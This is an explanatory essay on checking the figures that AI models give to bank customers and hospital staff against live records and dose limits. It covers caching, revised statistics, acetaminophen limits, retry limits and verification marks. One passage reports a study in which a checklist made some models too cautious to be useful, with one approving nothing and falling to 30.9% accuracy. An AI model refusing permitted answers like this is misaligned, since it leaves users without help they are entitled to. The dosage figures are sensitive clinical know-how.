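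*Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) notes that research on keeping copies of web pages up to date widely assumes random changes of this kind. Prices and balances are less random. A shop may change all its prices at midnight, so that a copy from 11:59 p.m. is wrong two minutes later. The formula also assumes that people ask at times unrelated to the changes, but customers often check their balance because they have just spent money or received their wages. The limits in the table are therefore too generous for balances.

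### Reading the live record and using one snapshot

For balances, the safest remedy is to read the primary database just before releasing the answer. This adds a short delay and more work for the database, and it can cost more. According to AWS's *Evaluate your DynamoDB table usage patterns*, a default read may return old data and uses half a unit of paid capacity for up to 4 KB, while a read guaranteed to be up to date uses a full unit. The extra cost is worth paying for a balance, but probably not for a branch's opening hours.

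A live read can still reject an answer that was correct when the model wrote it, if the records have changed since. If the customer makes three transactions a day and the model takes ten seconds to answer, the chance of a change in that time is about 0.035%, or three or four answers a day out of 10,000. When this happens, the software should fetch the new records and have the model write the answer again. If the answer uses placeholders, the software can instead insert the latest values at release, provided it also recalculates any derived figures.

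The database can also notify the software whenever a record changes. The software then fetches the new value, so it does not need to keep checking records that have stayed the same. Some notifications will get lost, so the bank still needs an age limit. If the software receives notifications for nine in ten price changes, the price changes without one only every 100 days on average, and the age limit for a 1% error rate rises from about 2.4 hours to 24.

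Notifications that a record has changed can also be false. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) treats each notification as extra ageing of the copy. If half of all notifications are false, each one halves the chance that the copy is still correct. For a price that also changes without notice every 10 days on average, that is the same as 6.9 days of ageing. A bank that receives few notifications can avoid this calculation by fetching the record again after each one.

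All the figures in an answer need to come from the same moment. Suppose the software reads a ledger balance of $1,631.02, the $200 purchase goes through, and the software then reads an available balance of $1,249.17. Each figure was correct when the software read it, but the difference between them implies that the bank is holding $381.85 for pending payments, when it is actually holding $181.85.

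By default, two successive reads in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can return different data, even within one transaction (a group of operations that the database handles together). PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes a stricter setting, Repeatable Read, which prevents this by using the same snapshot of the database, taken at one moment, for every read in the transaction. Under this setting, a transaction that only reads data never has to restart because of a conflict.

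The software should read a snapshot of everything it needs in one short transaction and close the transaction before the model starts writing. Just before release, the check should take a new snapshot and compare every figure with it, because the first one would miss any changes made since. A snapshot covers only one database, so if the balance and the loan are in separate systems, the software should record the time of each read and apply the age limit to the older one.

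### Official statistics that change after publication

A statistic can change long after the period it describes. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) revised American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The figure for January 2025 changed from a gain of 111,000 jobs to a loss of 48,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment each month from a survey of employers, and once a year it adjusts the estimates to match tax records from nearly all employers. Its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the latest correction to the number of jobs in March 2025 at 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. A small percentage error in the total can be a very large percentage error in the change from one month or year to the next.

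The sentence "The bureau reported growth of 584,000 for 2025" still correctly describes what the bureau reported in January 2026, but "The economy added 584,000 jobs in 2025" does not match the current estimate. To check both sentences, the software needs the old figure as well as the new one.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps such an archive, *ALFRED*. It shows that the bureau first reported an unemployment rate of 5.3% for January 1990 and revised it to 5.4% six years later. Revisions can also come quickly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What can ALFRED do for you?*, the first estimate for September 2017, a month with two hurricanes, was a loss of 33,000 jobs, but the next two estimates for that month were gains of up to 38,000.

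The check should use the latest version of a record unless the answer names an earlier publication date. If it accepted either version, the old figure of 584,000 would pass as current. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED* explains that the bank's web service returns today's version by default, so the software has to request an older one.

Mixing versions can produce badly wrong results. In the revised data, employment rose by 130,000, from 158,497,000 in December 2025 to 158,627,000 in January 2026. Subtracting the old December figure of 159,526,000 from the new January figure would turn that gain into a loss of 899,000 jobs. A check that looked up each level separately might pass both, because both are official figures. The software should take both from the same release.

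Scheduled revisions make age limits simpler. The bureau publishes its release dates in advance, so a copy can stay in use until the next release, when it must expire. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* reports that the preliminary revision for March 2026 lowers the number of jobs by 79,000, with the final figure due in February 2027.

### When "as of" is enough

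Last night's copy can confirm a balance if the sentence says the balance is from midnight. "Your available balance was $1,449.17 at midnight" is true even after the $200 purchase. The check then has to verify the stated time as well as the amount. "As of 9:14 a.m." is false if the software fetched the balance at 9:14 from the midnight copy, and "As of 1 March" is too vague because the customer had two different balances that morning.

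Stating the date of an old figure is enough when the user is asking about that date. An analyst asking about the first estimate of job growth needs the old figure, and a customer disputing a fee may need the balance from the day of the charge.

Giving the balance as of midnight is not enough when a customer asks, "Can I afford this now?", because they have to remember what they have spent since then and subtract it. The bank avoids making a false statement, but the customer still bears the risk of an overdraft. The assistant should use the live balance if it is available. If it is not, and the midnight copy is past its age limit, the bank should treat the current balance as unverified.

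Even a live balance should carry a time, because the customer may leave the chat open and read the message an hour later.

### Records that are current but wrong

Reading the live database does not help if its value is wrong, or if two live databases disagree. Sometimes two databases only seem to disagree because they define a figure differently. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers recorded 130,000 more jobs, while its survey of households recorded 528,000 more people in work. The household survey includes farm workers and many self-employed people whom the employer survey leaves out. It is also much less precise, so a monthly change has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. The check should compare a claim about payroll jobs with the employer survey, and a claim about the number of people in work with the household survey.

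The bank needs to decide in advance which system is authoritative when two systems really hold different values for the same thing. It should decide this for each field, since a system can be reliable for one fact and hold only a copy of another.

| Field | Authoritative system | Other systems that may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Available balance | Core account system | Mobile app's cache, reporting database |
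| Loan payment and due date | Loan system | Account system's list of upcoming payments |
| Customer's address | Customer records | Loan system, card system |
| Advertised savings rate | Product database | Website, branch leaflets |

When systems hold different values for the same record, the check should use only the authoritative value. Accepting a match with either system would let the wrong value pass, and averaging two due dates would produce a date that neither system holds. A majority vote could also let a wrong value pass, because three systems may have copied the same mistake from a fourth.

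A disagreement between the model's figure and the database record is still useful evidence about the data. If the software keeps the value the model was given, it can compare that value with the model's figure and the current record to narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Assistant's figure | Value in the prompt | Authoritative value | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,294.17 | $1,249.17 | $1,249.17 | The model miscopied the balance. |
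| $1,449.17 | $1,449.17 | $1,249.17 | The copy was stale, or the two systems disagree. |

The software can separate the two causes in the last row by comparing the systems again after the next refresh. A stale copy should then match the authoritative system, while a real conflict will remain. Failures caused by differences between the systems may be the most common kind. If a model miscopies one figure in 1,000 and the copy differs from the authoritative system for five in 1,000, about five in every six failures come from the data. Those failures should go to the people who maintain the databases, since changing the model or its prompt won't fix them.

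The bank can also test whether its records agree with each other. The ledger balance of $1,431.02 minus $181.85 in pending payments should equal the available balance of $1,249.17. If it doesn't, one of the records is wrong or the software read them at different moments. An unusually large change is another warning sign. According to the St. Louis Fed's account of its archive, an index of economic uncertainty jumped 300% on 6 January 2021 because of an error, which the index's publisher corrected the next day. Checking a statement against the index that day would have confirmed the wrong figure. A rule that flagged extreme changes would have caught the error, but it would also flag genuine shocks, so a person has to review whatever it flags.

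Neither test would find the clerk's mistake from the loan example, in which the agreement set the payment at $94.50 and every system held $84.50. To find such mistakes, the bank has to compare a sample of records with the signed agreements, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics compares its survey with tax records. When someone corrects the payment, the database should keep the old value and the dates it was entered and replaced. The bank can then find every customer the assistant told to pay $10 too little.

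## Checking dosages

Acetaminophen (also called paracetamol) has no single correct dose to check against, unlike a bank account, which has one available balance. The right amount of a drug depends on its form, how the patient takes it, the reason for treatment, and the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. Often a range of amounts is acceptable. When a hospital's assistant states a dose, the check may have to calculate limits for that patient before it can compare the dose with them.

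Official US labels show how much the dosage limits for one drug can vary. The tablet limits in the table come from labels that *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used to test language models. The rest follow from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for acetaminophen injection.

| Product and patient | Largest single dose | Most in 24 hours |
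|---|---|---|
| Extra Strength Tylenol, adult | 1,000 mg | 3,000 mg |
| Regular Strength Tylenol, adult | 650 mg | 3,250 mg |
| Injection, 70 kg adult | 1,000 mg | 4,000 mg |
| Injection, 40 kg adult | 600 mg | 3,000 mg |
| Injection, 8 kg infant | 120 mg | 480 mg |
| Injection, 3 kg newborn | 37.5 mg | 150 mg |

The last two rows apply only to fever, because nobody has established that the injection relieves acute pain in children under two. Some conditions on the label have no number. For patients with severe kidney impairment, the label suggests that longer intervals and a lower daily total may be necessary, but doesn't specify how much longer or lower. Software can't calculate a limit from that, so a dose for such a patient stays unverified until a pharmacist sets the limit.

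### Repeating a prescription already on file

If a patient asks how much of a drug their doctor prescribed, the assistant's answer has to match the prescription on file exactly. The check should compare the drug, strength, amount, route and frequency, since a correct number can still come with the wrong schedule. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone copying a methotrexate direction of "20 mg by mouth once weekly" as "once daily". The 20 mg is right, but the patient would take seven times the prescribed amount each week, which can be fatal.

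Their system, MEDIC, helped technicians at Amazon Pharmacy turn doctors' instructions into clear directions for patients. It worked in three stages:

1. A set of rules put the doctor's wording into a standard format.
2. A small language model picked out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information.
3. Ordinary software assembled the direction from these parts, using a catalogue of medicines.

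MEDIC stopped without suggesting a direction if a part conflicted with the catalogue or had several values, if a dose had no verb, if the frequency was missing, or if a tablet or capsule had no dose.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors a pharmacist would have had to catch. The best version of Claude, with ten examples in its prompt, made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC, and a model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 1.51 times as many. But MEDIC produced a direction for only about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those the model trained on past directions made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it stopped on the difficult prescriptions, while the other model answered them with misleadingly high confidence. For errors in dose or frequency alone, the difference between these two models was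 small enough to be due to chance.

When Amazon put MEDIC into use, the number of direction errors that pharmacists caught fell by 33% compared with the previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. MEDIC also compared what technicians typed with the doctor's instruction and flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors. Its live performance differed from that figure, and Pais and colleagues attribute the difference partly to unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

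MEDIC was meant to carry over the doctor's instruction correctly, and a pharmacist still had to judge whether the instruction was right. An assistant that repeats prescriptions has the same limitation, so the hospital should also check each prescription against the drug's dose limits when a doctor enters it. If a pharmacist approves an unusually high dose, the software can store the approval and let the assistant repeat that dose without a new warning each time.

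### Calculating limits for a new dose

When the assistant proposes a dose, there is no prescription to match. Suppose it proposes intravenous acetaminophen for an adult who weighs 40 kg. For patients aged 13 and over who weigh less than 50 kg, the FDA label recommends 15 mg per kilogram every 6 hours or 12.5 mg per kilogram every 4 hours. The maximum is 75 mg per kilogram in 24 hours. For the six-hour schedule, the software calculates:

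1. Single dose: 15 × 40 = 600 mg
2. Doses per day: 24 ÷ 6 = 4
3. Scheduled daily total: 4 × 600 = 2,400 mg
4. Daily maximum: 75 × 40 = 3,000 mg

The daily maximum covers acetaminophen from every source. If the patient has also taken 1,000 mg in tablets, the total is 3,400 mg and the proposal should fail the check.

Let *w* be the patient's weight in kilograms, *d* the single dose in milligrams, *h* the hours between doses, *n* the number of doses in any 24 hours, and *o* the acetaminophen from other products in that time. The dose has to satisfy three conditions:

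*d* ≤ 15*w*

*h* ≥ 4

*nd* + *o* ≤ 75*w*

A proposed schedule can meet two of these limits and still be unsafe. For this patient, 600 mg every 4 hours is within the single-dose limit and respects the minimum interval, but six doses add up to 3,600 mg, which exceeds the 24-hour limit. The software also has to apply that limit to any 24-hour period. If the total restarted at midnight, the software would allow 600 mg at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m., 8 p.m., midnight and 4 a.m., which is the same 3,600 mg in only 20 hours.

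These conditions set no lower limit, so a dose of 60 mg would pass all three even though it is a tenth of what the patient needs. The label doesn't give a minimum, so the hospital's pharmacists have to choose one for each schedule. They also have to allow for rounding. *Individualized dosing in the precision medicine era*, a review, notes that calculated doses often don't match the vials and tablets on sale. The calculated dose for a 41 kg patient is 615 mg, but a nurse may reasonably give 600 mg. The pharmacists could accept doses up to 10% below the calculated one but none above the maximum.

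The calculation also depends on the recorded weight. Our 40 kg patient weighs about 88 pounds. If someone enters 88 in the kilograms field, the software will apply the rule for patients of 50 kg and over and allow 1,000 mg, which is 25 mg per kilogram of the patient's real weight. Every later step will then be consistent with the wrong weight. Comparing the entry with the patient's previous weight would probably reveal the mistake.

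A hospital needs thousands of such rules. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that keeps the dosage rules in a database with ranges for conditions such as age and kidney function. A language model breaks the review of a prescription into tasks, and the system uses fixed rules to write the database queries for each task. It then selects the dosage rule that fits the patient most closely. If no rule fits exactly, it tries a broader one, such as the rule for any kidney impairment, and finally the standard adult dose.

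On real hospital prescriptions, PharmGraph-Auditor's F1 score was 13.4% higher than that of conventional rule-based software. PharmGraph-Auditor also reports which patient data are missing, which matters because a blank kidney result must not lead to the standard adult dose. Software should fall back on a broader rule only when the patient's kidney function is recorded and no narrower rule covers it.

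### Three errors and the checks that catch them

The first and last statements in this table concern the 40 kg patient. The second concerns a patient prescribed levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone dosed in micrograms.

| The assistant writes | Correct dose | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| "Give 6,000 mg every 6 hours." | 600 mg every 6 hours | Single-dose limit: 6,000 mg is above 600 mg. |
| "Your levothyroxine dose is 50 mg a day." | 50 micrograms a day | Exact match after unit conversion: 50 mg is 50,000 micrograms. |
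| "Give 2,400 mg once a day." | 600 mg four times a day | Single-dose limit: 2,400 mg is above 600 mg. |

The last statement gives a daily total as a single dose, and checking only the daily total would miss the error because 2,400 mg is below 3,000 mg. GPT-4o-mini made this kind of mistake in Kousar and colleagues' study when it approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day after checking only that the total did not exceed 4,000 mg.

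People make decimal errors too. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analyses 21 error reports from an intensive care unit for newborns. Eleven contained enough detail to identify what had gone wrong, and six of those described decimal errors. Five of the six led to an infusion at ten times the intended rate. In one, someone programmed the pump to deliver 0.3 mL of norepinephrine per hour instead of the prescribed 0.03 mL.

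Another report involved a mix-up between milligrams and millilitres per hour. The FDA label for acetaminophen has a prominent warning about confusing the two units. The prepared solution contains 10 mg per millilitre, so a 600 mg dose is 60 mL, while 600 mL would contain 6,000 mg. The software needs the concentration of the exact product to check a volume.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the language model Claude made a tenfold error. For a 10 kg child on a dialysis machine, Claude recommended 320–400 mg a day of meropenem, an antibiotic, and gave this as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 24 hours and 10 kg gives 1.3–1.7, so recalculating one figure from the other would have caught the error. The daily dose was also wrong, but only a lower limit would have caught that, because the dose came to 32–40 mg per kilogram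 and the researchers' reading of the literature supported 80–120.

### What drug facts and calculators add

Models can do simple dose arithmetic well. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 nurses with three models on nine questions that supplied all the necessary numbers. In one question, a 10 kg child needed 10 mg per kilogram of a drug that came as 1.25 g in every 5 mL, so the correct dose was 100 mg, or 0.4 mL. ChatGPT-4o and Claude got every question right, the nurses averaged 93%, and the small Llama 3 8B scored 67%.

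Models do much worse when they have to decide which rule applies and whether they have enough information. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The correct answer was yes for 74 questions and no for 114. The other 42 lacked necessary information or required clinical judgement. Without help, the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited.

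The researchers then repeated the test with a sheet of drug facts, with a checklist (strength, previous doses, timing, 24-hour total and missing information), and with both. These are the results for GPT-5.6-terra, one of the newest models they tested:

| Added to the prompt | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
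| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The drug facts made all eight models more accurate overall, but six of them became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. The checklist reduced false approvals for every model, sometimes by making the model too cautious to be useful. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, slightly lower than if it had answered yes every time.

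Kousar and colleagues also tried a simple program that searched each question for the drug, dose and time and applied fixed rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 34% of those right. Most of the difficulty came from reading informal questions. A hospital already stores weights, previous doses and times in separate fields, so its software can avoid much of this difficulty. The software should confirm that every required field has a value before it calculates a limit.

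Giving the model a calculator helps only if the model uses it properly. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), models often chose the wrong medical calculator when a question was vague, and they rarely used the available reference material or tools. *Medmarks* (2026) records cases where a calculator returned the correct value but the model submitted a different one. Some strong models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not use the calculator or accept its result, apparently because of overconfidence. The software should therefore insert the calculated dose itself, or compare the model's final figure with the calculator's.

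For harder cases, even the reference value may be in dispute. In 2025, Hambrick and colleagues gave three cases of severe kidney injury to free versions of six chatbots. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the researchers' reading of the literature. OpenEvidence, which always cited relevant medical sources, reached 94%, and Gemini 28%. When one person gave the same case to the same chatbot three times, the highest daily dose it recommended was sometimes eleven times the lowest.

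Claude's answers agreed with the literature 69% of the time but with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, only 28% of the time. Because the result depends so much on the source, the hospital should choose one authoritative source in advance, as with the bank's conflicting databases.

Chatbots may also give worse answers about patients with weaker kidneys. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) scored 1,600 answers about the medicines of 100 older patients, using a German dosing database as the main reference. For three of the four chatbots, quality tended to fall as kidney function worsened. The correlations were weak, only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function, and the models dated from 2024. The score also covered citations and completeness, so it does not measure how often the doses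 were wrong.

*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate model trained to judge medical answers. It labels each answer safe or unsafe and gives a reason. The model checks for dose and unit errors, among many other risks, and labels an answer unsafe if missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved. In one example, an answer recommended a statin on the basis of official guidance that excluded patients with cholesterol above 190 mg/dL. The patient's cholesterol was 195, so the guidance could not justify the recommendation, though the drug may still have been appropriate.

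The largest version of MedGuard had an average F1 score of 87.4% on 11 tests of medical safety, compliance and ethics. That makes it useful for finding problems that nobody has written a rule for, but too unreliable to replace a direct check of a dose against its limit, such as 6,000 mg against 600 mg. The hospital should also record missing information separately from unsafe doses, since a nurse can supply a missing weight, for example, by weighing the patient.

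### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have used software to check prescriptions for decades, and doctors dismiss most of its warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 82–96.8% of alerts about doses. Reviewers judged 43.9–88.8% of those overrides appropriate, so most of the dismissed warnings in some hospitals were unnecessary, though a substantial share were warranted.

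The number of alerts explains part of this. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals generated 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, there were more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. After enough false alarms, clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that they then overlook the ones that could prevent harm.

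Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if wrong doses are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed doses are wrong, and the check catches nine of them but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It will raise about 509 alarms, of which about 500 are false. A pharmacist who reviews them all will find about one real error in every 57 alarms.

Infusion pumps have two kinds of dose limit. Staff can override a soft limit, but a hard limit forces them to change the settings or turn off the dose-checking software. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard-limit alerts were the least common kind but accounted for 68% of what the study counted as successful corrections.

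The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a correction. The data also can't show how many of the original settings would have harmed a patient. Souza and colleagues all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

Hard limits can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But in one study, an alert that was almost impossible to override delayed urgent treatment for four patients. The alert was meant to stop doctors from combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a particular antibiotic.

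A hospital can check an assistant more strictly than a doctor, with hard limits for the assistant's proposals and soft ones for doctors' orders. A doctor who orders more than the usual maximum may have a good reason, but an assistant should not propose such a dose on its own. If it proposes 6,000 mg, the software can reject the draft and have the model try again without interrupting anyone. Sending every rejected draft to a pharmacist would bring back alert fatigue, so the hospital should send only those the software can't resolve, such as a dose with no applicable rule.

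### The right dose of the wrong drug

A dose within every limit can still be dangerous if the patient should not take the drug. For the 40 kg adult, 600 mg of intravenous acetaminophen every 6 hours passes every calculation above. But the FDA label rules out the drug for anyone with severe liver disease or an allergy to it, and advises caution for patients with alcoholism, chronic malnutrition or severe dehydration. The software can check the patient's record for these conditions, but it will miss an unrecorded allergy.

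Drug interactions need a separate check. According to the label, taking 4,000 mg of acetaminophen a day by mouth over a long period can affect blood clotting in some patients on warfarin. That amount is the daily maximum for a larger adult, so a check of the dose alone would pass it.

Choosing suitable treatment is much harder for models than calculating a dose. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), older models wrote treatment plans for intensive-care patients, and between 16.3% and 57.1% of the plans contained a life-threatening recommendation. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 91 scenarios with prescribing errors to test a model that could retrieve reference information. A pharmacist working with the model got the best results, but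 was still only 61% accurate.

The label on a checked dose should therefore be limited to what the software can support, such as "Within the dose limits for a 40 kg adult". Judging whether the dose is safe for a particular patient requires a clinician who knows the diagnosis, the patient's history and the alternatives.

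## Deciding what to release

After checking each figure, the software has to decide what the user will see. A figure can match its record, differ from it, or have no record. The wording may also fit more than one record, or the database may not respond. The bank could handle these results as follows.

| Result | The assistant's draft | Action | The customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | "Your available balance is about $1,200." | Release | The same sentence |
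| Mismatch | "Your available balance is $1,294.17." | Replace the figure and check again | "Your available balance is $1,249.17." |
| No record | "Your overdraft limit is $500." | Omit the figure and tell the customer | "I can't find an overdraft limit for this account." |
| Ambiguous record | "Your balance is $1,431.02." | Rewrite the sentence and check again | "You have $1,249.17 available to spend. Your ledger balance is $1,431.02." |
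| Database unavailable | "Your available balance is $1,249.17." | Withhold the figure | "I can't look up your balance right now. Please try again in a few minutes." |

Omitting a figure without telling the customer can mislead them. Suppose the draft is "Your $84.50 payment is due on 3 March, and the late fee is $25", and the bank has no record of a late fee. If the software deletes the second half, the customer may conclude that paying late is free. It should release the first half and add that it can't confirm the late fee.

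Another option is to have the model regenerate the answer. This suits longer explanations, where one wrong figure may affect several sentences. A person should take over when new wording can't solve the problem, for example when a customer insists that their loan agreement sets the payment at $94.50 but every system shows $84.50.

The software can also show a figure and mark it as unverified. An analyst can then check it against the source. But a bank customer who sees a warning beside a wrong balance of $1,294.17 has no other figure to use, so the bank should withhold the balance.

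### When a correct figure makes the sentence false

Suppose the customer spent $145.00 in restaurants in January and $161.70 in February. The assistant swaps two digits and writes, "Your restaurant spending fell to $116.70 in February." If the software replaces only the amount, the customer reads, "Your restaurant spending fell to $161.70 in February." The amount is now right, but "fell" is wrong because spending rose. A second check that compared only amounts would pass this sentence.

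Correcting a figure can also make a conclusion wrong, even if the conclusion doesn't repeat that figure. If a model writes "Your balance is $1,294.17, so you can pay your $1,270 rent" and the software changes only the balance, to $1,249.17, a customer who follows the advice could overdraw the account.

The software should therefore replace a figure and keep the rest of the sentence only when the sentence just states that figure, as in "Your available balance is $1,249.17." If the sentence also contains a comparison, a conclusion or a percentage that depends on the figure, the software has to replace the whole sentence. The safest replacement is a sentence that the bank's staff wrote in advance for that kind of answer.

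If a model rewrites the sentence instead, it can make new mistakes, as one did in Fan and colleagues' brain-scan task. When asked to correct the restaurant spending, it might write "rose 10% to $161.70" instead of 12%, because it divided the $16.70 increase by February's spending rather than January's. The software should check every figure in a rewritten answer, including those that passed the first time.

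### Why retries need a limit

Letting the model retry until an answer passes can result in releasing a wrong answer. Each retry is another chance to produce either a correct answer or one with an error that the check can't detect, such as the correct balance of the wrong savings account.

Suppose 1,000 customers each ask a question, and 900 of the questions are easy. A draft answer to an easy question is right 99% of the time, and the check catches all the errors. For the 100 hard questions, 10% of drafts are right, 85% contain an error that the check catches, and 5% contain one that it misses. If each attempt is independent, the results are:

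| Attempts allowed | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 5 | 94 |
| 3 | 926 | 13 | 61 |
| No limit | 967 | 33 | 0 |

After one attempt, 94 customers have no answer. Unlimited retries would give 66 of them a right answer and 28 a wrong one. Nearly all the extra answers are to hard questions, where passing the check is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

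For a given kind of question, let *r* be the chance that a draft is right and passes, and *w* the chance that it is wrong and passes. The expected accuracy of the released answers is then *r*/(*r* + *w*), however many attempts the software allows. For the hard questions, that is 10/15, or 67%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this argument about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Its experiments were all on code, but the same limit on accuracy applies wherever an imperfect check decides when to stop.

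The ceiling is lower when the check is itself a language model, because these checks tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a checker that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a mathematics benchmark. If every wrong answer has a 33.6% chance of passing, a model that is always wrong has a 71% chance (1 − 0.664³) of getting at least one answer accepted in three independent attempts.

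If the prompt contains a stale record, retrying also won't help unless the software fetches the current one first. The software should leave the failed draft out of the new prompt, since an earlier answer can make a model less likely to follow the record.

For the bank, one retry is probably enough. If the second draft fails too, the software can use a prewritten sentence or pass the question to a member of staff.

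### Fail-closed and fail-open release

Even with a fail-closed check, the bank has to decide what to do with unverified figures. In Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers, only the badge is fail-closed, so unverified numbers stay visible without it. Fail-closed release also withholds the figure. Fail-open release releases it when the check is inconclusive, much as CEDAR marks a claim correct if none of its queries runs.

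The choice depends on how often unverified answers are wrong and how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that an unverified answer is wrong, *W* the harm of a wrong answer and *M* the harm of a missing one. Withholding is better when

*p* × *W* > *M*

Suppose the check's database is down for an hour. At 10,000 answers a day, about 417 customers would ask a question in that hour. If 4.3% of the answers contain a mistake, as in the earlier example, releasing them unchecked (failing open) would give about 18 customers a wrong figure, while withholding them (failing closed) would leave all 417 without an answer. Withholding is better only if a wrong answer does at least 23 times as much harm as a missing one.

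For a balance, the choice between releasing and withholding is fairly close. A wrong balance can lead to a $34 overdraft fee, but most customers who are told a balance that is $45 too high will never overdraw. If the balance is missing, the customer usually has to spend a minute opening the bank's app. The outage makes withholding the better choice, because the assistant probably can't get a current balance either, and its figures will be wrong more often than usual.

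None of this justifies releasing a figure that has failed its comparison, because the failure is evidence of an error and *p* is then far above 4.3%.

| Figure | Harm if wrong | Harm if missing | If the check can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | The patient may get an overdose. | Treatment may start late. | Withhold it and alert a pharmacist at once. |
| Available balance | The customer may overdraw. | The customer has to look elsewhere. | Withhold it. |
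| Branch opening hours | The customer may waste a trip. | The customer has to look elsewhere. | Release a recent copy with its date. |
| Phone number for stolen cards | The customer can't block the card. | The customer can't block the card. | Use a prewritten sentence that staff keep up to date. |

The last row is an exception because a missing number does as much harm as a wrong one. The bank should make sure this answer never depends on a model or a live lookup.

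### What users make of verification marks

Solatorio warns that users may take a badge on one number as a guarantee of the whole answer, and leaves studying how people respond to the badges to future work. It is therefore unclear whether customers would notice a missing badge. Research on related labels gives some reason for concern.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course in which an expert had checked AI-written study materials. Students' accounts suggest that they relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the material themselves. That was reasonable, since somebody had checked it, but they were trusting a person they knew from tutorials. A label from an anonymous checker might be trusted less. The study also warns that a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless, for instance because the material has grown faster than the time available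 to check it.

Marks that express doubt can also have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of showing people how confident a model was. Marks on individual words made users agree with the AI more. Marks on the relations stated in an answer did not, but users who saw them searched the internet less and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the marks instead of checking the answers themselves.

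When figures are unmarked, many people check only those that look suspicious. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of how people handle errors, reported verifying answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone who checks this way would miss a balance with two swapped digits, because it doesn't seem wrong or unclear.

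These studies suggest that the bank should limit each mark to what the software checked. "Matches your account at 9:14 a.m." is better than "Verified" because the customer can see what the software compared and when. But the research covers study materials, confidence marks and general chatbot use, so it can't show how a bank's customers would read a mark on a balance.

The mark should also link to the evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots, distinguishes wording that merely suggests authority, such as "according to the official notice", from a link to the notice itself. The bank's equivalents are "according to our records" and a link to the customer's list of transactions. A model can write "according to our records" even when no one has checked them, so the bank should instruct it not to use that phrase.

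### Delay and streaming

Most chat assistants stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. A check before release can't work that way, because the customer may read a wrong balance before the software has compared it with the database record.

The simplest solution is to hold back the whole answer until the software has checked every figure. For longer answers, the software can hold back one sentence at a time and check it while the model writes the next. Suppose the model takes half a second to write each of three sentences, and each check takes 0.3 seconds. If the software checked everything at the end, the full answer would appear after 1.8 seconds. If it checked sentence by sentence, the three sentences would appear after 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 seconds, so the customer could start reading a second earlier.

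The software has to recognise where a sentence ends. If it treats every full stop as an ending, it will split "$1,249.17" at the decimal point and check $1,249. It should also hold back sentences that contain no digits but depend on a figure, such as "That is enough to cover your rent."

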